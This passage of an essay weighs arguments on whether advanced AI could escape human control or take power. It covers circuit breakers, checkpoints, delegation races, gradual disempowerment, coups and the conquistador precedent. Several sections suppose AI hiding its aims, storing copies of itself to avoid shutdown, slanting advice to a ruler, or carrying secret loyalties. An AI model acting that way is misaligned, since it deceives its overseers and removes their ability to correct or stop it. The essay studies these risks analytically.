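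Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared loss of control as two steps: AI gains power as it becomes more capable, and then escapes control once it is powerful. They accept that capabilities may increase indefinitely, and propose to prevent the first step. For example, operators can give each system access only to what its task requires, and can install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a human to approve every action, because either the human would start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win.

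The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a similar argument using chess. Someone playing against a chess program can run another copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives them about an even chance. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee says the relevant contest is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months.

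But chess also shows how this defence can fail. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, recall that teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since the release of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, presumably because the humans no longer add anything. A person who copies moves without understanding them may win, but only if the adviser is honest. If developers train both AIs by similar methods, both could have goals that nobody intended. Lee answers that people can already copy a model and retrain it to behave differently, and will probably still be able to do so. That would help only if the retraining changes the AI's goals as well as how it behaves when observed.

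Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks resemble chess. Extreme speed seldom matters, and where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep control of the whole system. They think people are already close to the limit of possible performance in other areas. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Experiments can test the prediction about persuasion. But their essay leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap if the question is who would win a struggle for power.

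*AI is not normal technology* (2026) objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's more recent position is less open to that objection. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that the pace of AI's effects will depend on human and organisational change, and they reject the view that a superintelligence would simply remove these bottlenecks. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years.

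Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. That is sensible as medical policy, but it also shows why bottlenecks are an uncertain protection against AI gaining power. Many bottlenecks are rules and habits that people can change, and people have good reasons to change some of them.

### Hands, factories and money

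Lee argued in 2023 that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He wrote that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

His later review adds a historical case. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained significant political power. Their ideas were useless without enriched uranium and intercepted messages, which took a government's resources to obtain, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge. The case shows that brilliant people don't automatically gain power, even when they are indispensable, but these scientists were not trying to take over, so it is weaker evidence about an AI that wants power.

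The obvious reply is that an AI with money can hire people. One of Lee's readers pointed out that anyone can earn money in a remote job and pay people in cities they will never visit to act for them. In the discussion on Understanding AI, Lee answered by imagining an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers and tries to build an army. It would need permits for its factories, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Its recruits would work out what they were building, and some would tell the government. If it built on a deserted island, it would first need ports and airports, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

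This is a good answer to the idea of a secret army, but an AI might not need an army. Another reader suggested that it could take over systems whose instructions people already follow, such as the computers that direct packers in an Amazon warehouse or a map service that directs millions of drivers. Lee had trouble seeing how an AI could get from causing traffic jams to ruling the world. He agreed that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, so he wants to keep it away from weapons and key infrastructure.

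Lee also doubts that an AI could talk people into helping it. He wrote on Understanding AI that people are most easily persuaded by those they trust, preferably face to face, and that an AI starts with no friends. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* (2023) argues instead that many people would side with a useful AI as long as the damage fell on somebody else. It also expects that an AI that needs people to pay its server bills and repair its cables would domesticate them instead of killing them. If that is right, AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction far better than from disempowerment.

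An AI would depend on human hands only until robots could do the work. For this reason, one of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, but admitted that the ban would have a huge economic cost and would have to apply worldwide.

Physical experiments would slow an AI down too. Lee says a million fast AIs could design a rocket much sooner than human engineers, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Lee thinks simulations cannot entirely replace the tests, because every simulation simplifies, and only a test can show whether it has simplified in the right places. A reader objected that engineers use data from earlier projects to get a new skyscraper right the first time. But past data is most helpful for things similar to what people have built before, so it would help an AI less with a radically new weapon. For that, the AI would have to run many tests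 at once, which takes many laboratories as well as many AIs.

### The limits of long-range strategy

Barak and Edelman, writing in late 2022, accept that AI may far surpass humans in many technical fields, but doubt that it would have much of an advantage in long-range strategy. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because others can judge the design on its merits when it is finished. Planning a company's next ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the plan with confidence until the company has carried it out. As forecasts reach further ahead, their errors grow until the most sophisticated method does no better than a rule of thumb. In weather forecasting, heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by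 AI would have a significant advantage over a competitor with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if, in several key areas, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals. Otherwise, people using AI tools with short-term goals could compete with them.

Barak and Edelman also give a reason why training for long-term goals is hard. Suppose a system learns by trial and error and gets a reward only at the end of a task. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward after H steps is (1 − p)ᴴ. With a 1 per cent risk at each step, the system succeeds about 37 per cent of the time in a task of 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts in a task of 1,000 steps. When they wrote, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. AI agents have since learned to carry out long tasks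 on computers, so the obstacle was less severe than it seemed, though such tasks are still much shorter than a ten-year plan.

A reader of their essay questioned the division between the professions, since scientists also pursue long programmes and politicians often look no further than the next election. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually turned it into a proof.

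A stronger reply, from a commenter on Understanding AI, is that the instability that makes a system hard to predict can also make it easy to control. Nobody can predict where a broom balanced on someone's palm will be pointing in a minute, but small, quick corrections keep it upright. Likewise, an AI that reacted faster than people do could steer events without forecasting them years ahead. It would also need access to the right controls, and steering something as large as a country would probably take many AIs acting in many places.

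Unpredictability also gives an AI more reason to gather general-purpose resources. An agent that cannot foresee the next ten years does not know exactly what it will need, so it is better off with money and allies that will be useful whatever happens.

### Cleverness and numbers

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent, because human-level AIs could quickly rival human civilisation in total population and resources. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation. His argument turns Grace's point about shared knowledge against her conclusion, because if societies are powerful and lone geniuses are not, then the danger is a society of AIs.

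Several replies to the objection work only if there are many AIs. It would take many to replace a corporation's whole workforce, build up a body of knowledge that humans do not share, or earn enough from ordinary work to hire people on a large scale. A single system could have social skill, speed and the patience to hide its aims. These would make it a formidable adviser or swindler, but few of the many formidable advisers and swindlers in history have ruled a country.

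Having many copies helps an AI gain power only if the copies work together for their own ends. Grace notes that the outcome depends on how much of the world's thinking AIs do, and how much of that serves their own goals instead of the tasks people gave them. If AIs did half of the world's thinking but spent only a thousandth of their effort on gaining power for themselves, that would be one part in 2,000 of the world's thinking. Other copies would be working for people and could help look for the ones seeking power. One of Lee's readers doubts that an AI would even be aligned with itself, since individual humans often are not and corporations are even less so. Copies of one model should find it easier to agree than rival politicians do, but they would still have to coordinate without their owners noticing.

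Every copy of an AI also needs chips in a data centre that somebody owns, so a population of AIs large enough to rival humanity can exist only if the owners choose to run it or lose track of what their machines are doing.

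## The objection that rulers would not hand over power

The owners of AI data centres have to obey governments, which can enforce their orders with courts, police and armies. The people who run those governments have spent their careers acquiring power. They can refuse to install an AI system, send engineers to inspect it, or switch it off.

The objection only requires rulers to be selfish. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled how a dictator chooses a chief minister. A competent minister can better judge whether a plot against the dictator is likely to succeed, and so whether to join it. Dictators who feel vulnerable therefore prefer loyal but less competent ministers, even though this makes for worse government. Such a dictator would have good reason to distrust a superintelligence. But an AI has no family, faction or visible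 ambition, so the dictator might trust it more than any minister.

### "You just don't build it"

The simplest way to keep power from a dangerous machine is not to build it. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that LeCun told a press event in Paris that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. He added, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it".

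In an interview with Griffiths (2023), LeCun said that AGI will not simply emerge. Engineers will have to build it on purpose, starting with systems much less intelligent than people, which they can run in a closed environment and turn off. LeCun also argued that only people with bad intentions have a reason to build a dangerous machine, because nobody wants to buy one. As a precedent, LeCun noted that in the 1950s engineers seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the US government paid for work on a nuclear-powered rocket, Project Orion. Both ideas were abandoned because of the danger.

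In an earlier online exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun argued more bluntly that the usual worries about AI would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

The nuclear car is good evidence that people can abandon a promising technology, but its dangers were obvious and it offered drivers little that petrol did not. Governments that did without nuclear cars still built nuclear weapons, because they feared what a rival would do with such weapons. AI's makers want it to be safe, as the nuclear car's makers did, but rivals are also afraid to be without it, as they were with nuclear weapons.

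LeCun's views about current technology also cast some doubt on the prediction. In the same interview, he called large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. That bet runs until 2028, but companies have continued to build more powerful language models and give them more tasks. LeCun had a safer design in mind, but said nobody had built it yet, so nobody knew whether it worked.

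The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued the other side in Toronto, told Griffiths that AI thinkers had long recommended keeping powerful systems off the internet and not teaching them to write code or manipulate people. Tegmark said that by 2023 companies had abandoned all these precautions under commercial pressure. No catastrophe followed, so the companies could reply that the precautions were unnecessary. Even so, precautions offer little protection if people drop them when they become expensive.

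In *Munk AI debate* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares the two sides to people discussing citywide fires. Such fires are rare because fire brigades and building codes stop them from spreading. An outside observer can reasonably say that citywide fires are not a big problem, but the head of the fire brigade should not think so. Likewise, LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said people had to admit the risk to solve it. If LeCun turns out to be right, it will be partly because other people worried about the risk.

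### Five checkpoints

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn remarks of this kind into an explicit argument, which they call "checkpoints for intervention". A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several points at which they could stop it. People would have to:

- build the superintelligence;
- give up control of the resources it needs;
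- develop a fully automated economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- fail to shut it down once it became a threat.

Since people can intervene at each point, the argument concludes that they are able to prevent the disaster.

Blake Richards and co-authors, who make this objection, add that an AI that needs people to make its chips and electricity would want to preserve them, much as people need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also raised the objection in 2016, when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to exterminate them. By 2023 he saw AI as an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it.

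Swoboda and colleagues find most of the checkpoints weak because they come after the superintelligence exists. It could earn money on the financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, and store copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Shutting it down might also disrupt the power grid or the banks. A president also could not switch off copies running in another country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

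This criticism depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined. Human precautions are more likely to work against an AI that excels at some things and is poor at others, which is the kind that rulers will meet first. The usefulness of the later checkpoints therefore depends on how long that stage lasts.

Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a system is the most promising checkpoint, but they see two difficulties. Developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance, although new abilities have often surprised them and tools for interpreting an AI's inner workings can mislead. Developers would also have to agree to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and no leading company paused. That is some evidence that companies would not stop voluntarily,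 but it is weak evidence of what they would do under a law that also bound their competitors.

The argument's conclusion is also only that people *can* stop a dangerous AI, while the objection requires that they *will*. Several checkpoints help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the five has a four-in-five chance of stopping a dangerous system. If they fail independently, one such system in 3,125 gets through. If they always fail together, from a shared cause such as fear of a foreign rival, one in five gets through.

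### The servant who becomes the master

The oldest reply to the objection is that, although nobody would hand over power on purpose, people could lose it gradually. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery because of a treatise about where machines were heading. Its author grants that machines are servants but argues that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", and that by the time people notice, they can't manage without machines. He reckons that if every tool and machine vanished at once, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. In this account, machines become masters without wanting to rule. People improve them because it is profitable, and more and more people spend their lives tending boilers and engines.

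The Erewhonians did eventually refuse. They scrapped everything invented in the previous 271 years and fought a civil war over it, so even in the novel the drift could be reversed, though with great difficulty. A second Erewhonian writer in Butler's book argues that machines are merely extra limbs that make their owners stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor's modern view of AI as a tool resembles that reply.

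More than 150 years later, people depend on machines far more than Butler's readers did and still direct them. This counts somewhat against Butler, but a machine that makes decisions is different from a boiler. A boiler makes no decisions, so depending on one means depending on the people who make and fuel it.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, updated the argument in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had taken it from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane but did not dismiss the argument for that reason.

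According to the passage, people might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have to accept whatever the machines decided. Humanity would neither hand over power voluntarily nor lose it to a machine revolt. People would first let machines make more decisions because the results were better. Then the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off would be suicide.

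A ruler who sees this coming can prepare for it. Governments already pay to stockpile oil and grain so that they don't depend on foreign suppliers, and they could pay officials to keep practising work that AI does better. But keeping those skills in reserve looks most wasteful when the AI has worked well for years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of this kind of complacency and compares it to the way states have come to assume that nuclear deterrence will never fail because it hasn't yet.

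### Advice that a ruler cannot judge

Economists call part of this difficulty the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who knows more about it and may want something different. For example, a homeowner can't tell whether the roof needs replacing, and the roofer who says it does will get the job.

As LeCun pointed out, many rulers already have staff who are cleverer than they are. Whether rulers remain in charge depends on how often they can usefully disagree with their advisers. Suppose a president faces a series of choices between two options and would pick the better one 70 per cent of the time. An AI adviser picks it 95 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 32 per cent of cases. The president will be right in 3.5 per cent of all cases and the AI in 28.5 per cent, so a president who overrules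 the AI will be wrong about eight times out of nine.

A sensible president would soon stop overruling an AI whose advice turned out well even when it had looked wrong. If the AI then slanted one recommendation in a hundred towards some aim of its own, the president could hardly tell that recommendation apart from the others. The president would still hold office and sign the decisions, but the AI would be making them.

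However, principals can sometimes check an agent's work without understanding its reasoning. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, but a hospital can count how many of the surgeon's patients die. This works when results come quickly and in large numbers, but a country decides only once whether to join an alliance, and the effects take decades to appear. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have the smallest advantage in such long-range decisions. That would give rulers the least reason to defer to AI on the decisions they are least able to check. But if Barak and Edelman are wrong, rulers could lose control over these decisions without noticing.

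A ruler could use another AI to check the first one's advice. In the online exchange, LeCun claimed that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous superintelligence would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. That rule is doubtful now that general-purpose language models have overtaken specialised programs in many language tasks. A ruler who can't judge the first AI's advice would also have to decide whether to believe the second AI.

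Speed makes supervision harder still. In Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre imagines a military commander whose AI works many times faster than people and repeatedly gives good advice. Aguirre asks when the commander's role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that superintelligent AI would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. Aguirre compares the person in charge to a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the staff. If the staff worked 50 times as fast as their boss, they would get through almost a year's work between weekly meetings. Even perfectly loyal staff would have to settle most questions before the boss had heard of them. The boss could order them to wait for approval, but the company would then lose most of the benefit of their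 speed.

### Two states and a decision to delegate

A state that makes its AI wait may face a rival that doesn't. Tegmark told Griffiths that companies with AI chief executives would outcompete those without, as would armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments. Whether rulers would give in to this pressure depends on how dangerous they think delegation is.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two states each choose whether to leave important decisions to people or delegate them to AI. A state that delegates loses control of its AI with probability p, and then gets nothing. The table gives the average result for one of the states.

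| | Rival keeps human deciders | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps human deciders** | 3 | 1 |
| **State delegates** | 4(1 − p) | 2(1 − p) |

If p is below 0.25, each state does better by delegating whatever its rival does, because 4(1 − p) is more than 3 and 2(1 − p) is more than 1. If p is 0.1, for example, a state that delegates alone can expect 3.6, compared with 3 if both hold back, so each is tempted to delegate. But when both delegate, each can expect only 1.8. Both rulers are then worse off than if both had held back, and each runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, although neither wanted to give up any power.

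If p is between 0.25 and 0.5, an agreement can hold. When p is 0.4, a state whose rival keeps its word gets 3 by holding back and only 2.4 by delegating. But if it expects the rival to cheat, it does better by delegating too, which gets it 1.2 instead of 1. So the agreement depends on trust, or on inspectors who can see what the other side is doing.

Above 0.5, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and the objection is right even without a treaty.

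These thresholds apply to the risk as rulers estimate it, which may differ from the actual risk. A ruler who thinks that p is 0.1 will delegate even if it is actually 0.6. Rulers may also fear defeat more than the example assumes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". If a state that holds back alone gets 0 in the example instead of 1, it does better to delegate whenever its rival does, unless loss of control is certain. An agreement on restraint can still hold if p is above 0.25.

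An AI that escaped from one state might also ruin the other. Suppose that a loss of control anywhere leaves both states with nothing, and that the two AIs fail independently. The thresholds stay the same, because a state can't protect itself from its rival's AI by giving up its own. But the expected payoffs fall. If p is 0.2 and both states delegate, there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one AI escapes, and each state's expected payoff is 1.28 instead of 1.6.

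When there are many states, the least cautious one may decide for everyone. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and takes looser US controls on chip exports as a sign that the US government is not consistently racing either. Rulers who don't believe they are in a race lose less by holding back. Real states can also delegate one task at a time, and some leaders have promised to keep humans involved in certain military decisions.

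### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from rulers to whole societies. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a firm needs staff. Gradual disempowerment removes this second reason. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would, like one funded by oil, have less need to keep its citizens prosperous or content. Elections might continue, but voters would have little labour or tax money to withhold if the government ignored them.

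Reliance on AI in one part of society would also encourage it in others. Companies that grew rich from AI could lobby for laws that favoured it, and AI-made news and entertainment could make people more comfortable with relying on it. Rulers would come to rely on it too. A minister whose department consists of AI systems can still give orders, but depends on those systems to explain the choices and to report whether anyone carried out the orders.

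The account assumes that technical progress would be uninterrupted and that people would be rather passive. Workers losing their wages would still have votes for some time, and could use them to demand a share of the profits or a slower pace. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a country that slowed down would fall behind, but then their argument depends on the kind of competition in the two-state example, which treaties could limit.

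A further objection is that faithful AI systems would warn people that they were losing influence and help them do something about it. This is a strong argument against the idea that all of humanity would lose control without noticing. But faithful advice to each person doesn't solve a problem that arises between them. In the two-state example, a perfectly honest adviser would tell each ruler to delegate when p is 0.1. A better adviser might propose a treaty instead, and AI could help monitor it, but both rulers would have to agree.

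If AI remains faithful to its owners, the owners keep their power. The people who lose influence are then everyone else.

### Rulers who need nobody else

According to the passage that Joy quoted, people might keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite would control the large systems and would no longer need the labour of the masses. In this case, the objection would be correct, because rulers would refuse to hand power to AI, but they would also use AI to take power from other people.

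Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power illegally needs helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the country running. Those helpers can refuse, which protects even countries with weak laws. AI that could replace them would remove this protection.

Davidson and colleagues are concerned about three situations. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him or her instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that an army that bought them would depend on systems loyal to someone else. Or a few people might have sole use of AI much more capable than anyone else's, and get better help with strategy, weapons and hacking than the rest of the state could use against them.

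None of this requires an AI with goals of its own, so a coup could succeed even if engineers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, and that obedience would help the plotters. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to assist in coups, outside experts to check them for secret loyalties, and several groups to share access to the most capable ones. Letting AI refuse conflicts with the demand that rulers keep complete control. As Aguirre notes in the essay on AGI, an AI that declines an explicit order, even for good reasons, is not fully under the control of whoever gave it. A society has to choose how far its AI should be able to disobey, since allowing more disobedience gives it some protection against a human dictator but takes away some protection against AI.

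In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence already serves the powerful, because it makes the heads of AI companies look like indispensable guardians and draws attention away from what they are doing now. O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that money won. The episode supports the view that people at the top hold on to power, but it also shows that a formal right to switch something off can fail when too many people depend on that thing, as the board's right to dismiss Altman did.

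A ruler who had replaced an army with machines would be in a weaker position than that board, because if the machines stopped obeying, the ruler would have no soldiers to send to the data centre.

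## Precedents: other species, conquests, and servants who took power

Both sides of the debate appeal to history. The second species argument starts from human dominance over other animals, and some writers compare a future AI to the Spanish conquistadors. Medieval courts provide examples of servants who took power from their masters. The relevance of each precedent depends on whether greater intelligence caused the change of power and whether the same causes would apply to AI.

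### Toddlers and apes

If humans dominate other animals because each human is better at reasoning in general, even small children should outdo apes at most kinds of reasoning. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), comparing 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school, so their culture had taught them relatively little.

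Each participant did 16 tasks. Ten tested reasoning about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. Six tested social skills, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
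| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones, with the widest gap in copying. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have a special talent for learning from and communicating with each other, and that the results do not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

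The children beat the chimpanzees on three physical tasks that required an understanding of cause and effect, so the researchers suggest that the human speciality may instead be a grasp of hidden causes, of which other people's thoughts are one example. The ages also limit the conclusion. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead, so we can't tell from this test how much of an adult's superior reasoning comes from that growth and how much from teaching.

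Scores on such tests are also a poor guide to which animals have power. Two later papers, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, report that other species score close to great apes on similar tests. Chimpanzees can even beat people at some tasks. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016) says that a trained chimpanzee is often better than a person at remembering the order of ten digits that flash briefly on a screen, though the training may partly explain this.

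### Cumulative culture

Copying makes cumulative culture possible. People pass on knowledge and tools and improve them over generations, until a society has far more than any one person could invent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans dominate the globe because of the "collective brains" of their societies, not because of their innate intelligence.

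He supports this with the fate of explorers who lost touch with their own society. The example in an article from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is Sir John Franklin, who died in the Arctic in the 1840s with 128 officers and crew after ice trapped their ships off King William Island. Inuit had lived in the region for centuries. Franklin's men were presumably just as intelligent, but nobody had taught them how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

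Culture also explains why human power came so late. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. Long before farming, people used fire, settled several continents and probably helped to wipe out many large animals. The writer David Chapman, quoted in a comment under the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, therefore overstates a little when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. But these early people had no cities, armies or engines, and a great leap in brainpower is not the reason their descendants have them.

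Culture and intelligence may both explain human dominance. In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together. For example, language made knowledge more valuable because people could trade it as well as use it. If he is right, intelligence helps to explain why only humans built up such a culture, and culture explains why it took them so long to become powerful. The second species argument would then be partly right about the cause of human dominance, but wrong that it was a contest between individual brains.

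### Clever animals that do not rule

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards but do not rule them. Lions and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees. If greater intelligence reliably brought control, chimpanzees should control these less intelligent animals. The post's author, a self-described non-expert, knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals wipe out or control less intelligent ones. The author suspects that humans crossed some threshold that no other animal has reached, and considers it an open question whether another lies between humans and AI.

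A commenter on the post adds a reason why the smarter side need not win, taken from a model that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. Two animals want the same piece of food, which is worth V to either of them. Each can fight or give way, and if both fight, the loser suffers an injury that sets it back by C. When C is larger than V, the population evolves until a proportion V/C of the animals fight. If V is 2 and C is 10, one in five fights and the rest give way. An animal known never to back down will beat a cleverer one that can see how much a fight could hurt it.

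Nuclear deterrence follows some of this logic, and it might protect people from an AI that had a lot to lose. But the model assumes that the two sides are equally good at fighting. It offers no protection against an AI that could win with little damage to itself.

### Whether the step from ape to human can happen again

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the gap between AI and humans could not be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. He says humans have a symbolic language that can express abstract ideas and technology that each generation improves, while chimpanzees entirely lack both. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences. For example, a species can go from having no physics to having some only once, and after that it can only improve what it has.

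Vinding thinks people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. We know it would have to obey the laws of physics, and we could use economics and game theory to work out roughly how it would compete for resources. He also points out that most of the change took place between early humans and modern ones, in networks of people who shared ideas and tools, so a better brain in a single machine would be unlikely to produce a similar leap by itself. Vinding thinks this makes a sudden takeover by one system less likely, though he does not think it makes AI safe.

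The usual reply is Grace's point that AI can absorb human culture all at once. Commenters on the forum post add that AI could pass knowledge on much faster. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and the expertise is lost when the expert dies, while copying everything an AI had learned could take minutes.

This is a good answer to the claim that culture protects us, but it shows only that an AI can catch up with people by absorbing their culture. Another commenter observes that a language model built in 1950, with the necessary computers but no internet to learn from, might not have been able to do much. People still have the culture that the AI absorbed, whereas chimpanzees never shared in it. To leave people behind, AI systems would have to add to human knowledge faster than people could follow.

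Vinding's argument also has a gap, because even if humans and AI differ only in degree, that difference can be enough to decide who rules. The Spaniards conquered the Aztecs, though both had language, cities and technology that improved over time.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made this comparison in a 2020 post for AI Impacts. He was answering people who thought an AI would need almost godlike powers to take over, because it would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes three men from the early 1500s who came close to disproving this.

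Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and over 200,000 lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage and ruled through him for months. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. A revolt drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, but he returned the next year and captured it.

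Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor, Atahualpa, to a meeting, ambushed his attendants and took him prisoner. The Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa, then killed him and ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

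Kokotajlo credits these successes to technology that was better, though not overwhelmingly so, and to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one, and so never has to be stronger than everyone at once.

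This is a serious answer to the objection that an AI would start with no money, soldiers or factories. Cortés also started with little by local standards, and he used other people's resources. But Kokotajlo's conquerors drew on experience of earlier conquests, and no AI will have taken over a country before. He suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for that experience, which may be true, but these cases can't show it.

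### Allies, disease and steel

Historians would object to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books, calls the question of how so few men beat such large empires misleading. Tens of thousands of local people fought on the Spanish side, for reasons of their own. The Publishers Weekly review of historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* calls the conquest in many respects a civil war.

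Kokotajlo's own figures support them. He gives figures of about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies at the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so at most about one soldier in 80 was Spanish.

The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcalans first fought the Spaniards and then joined them, providing warriors, food, local knowledge and refuge. They misjudged what victory would mean. Mesoamerican empires usually took tribute from the states they defeated and left them to run their own affairs, but Spain was starting to build an empire that ruled its subjects directly. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, but it had helped a far more intrusive power take control of the region.

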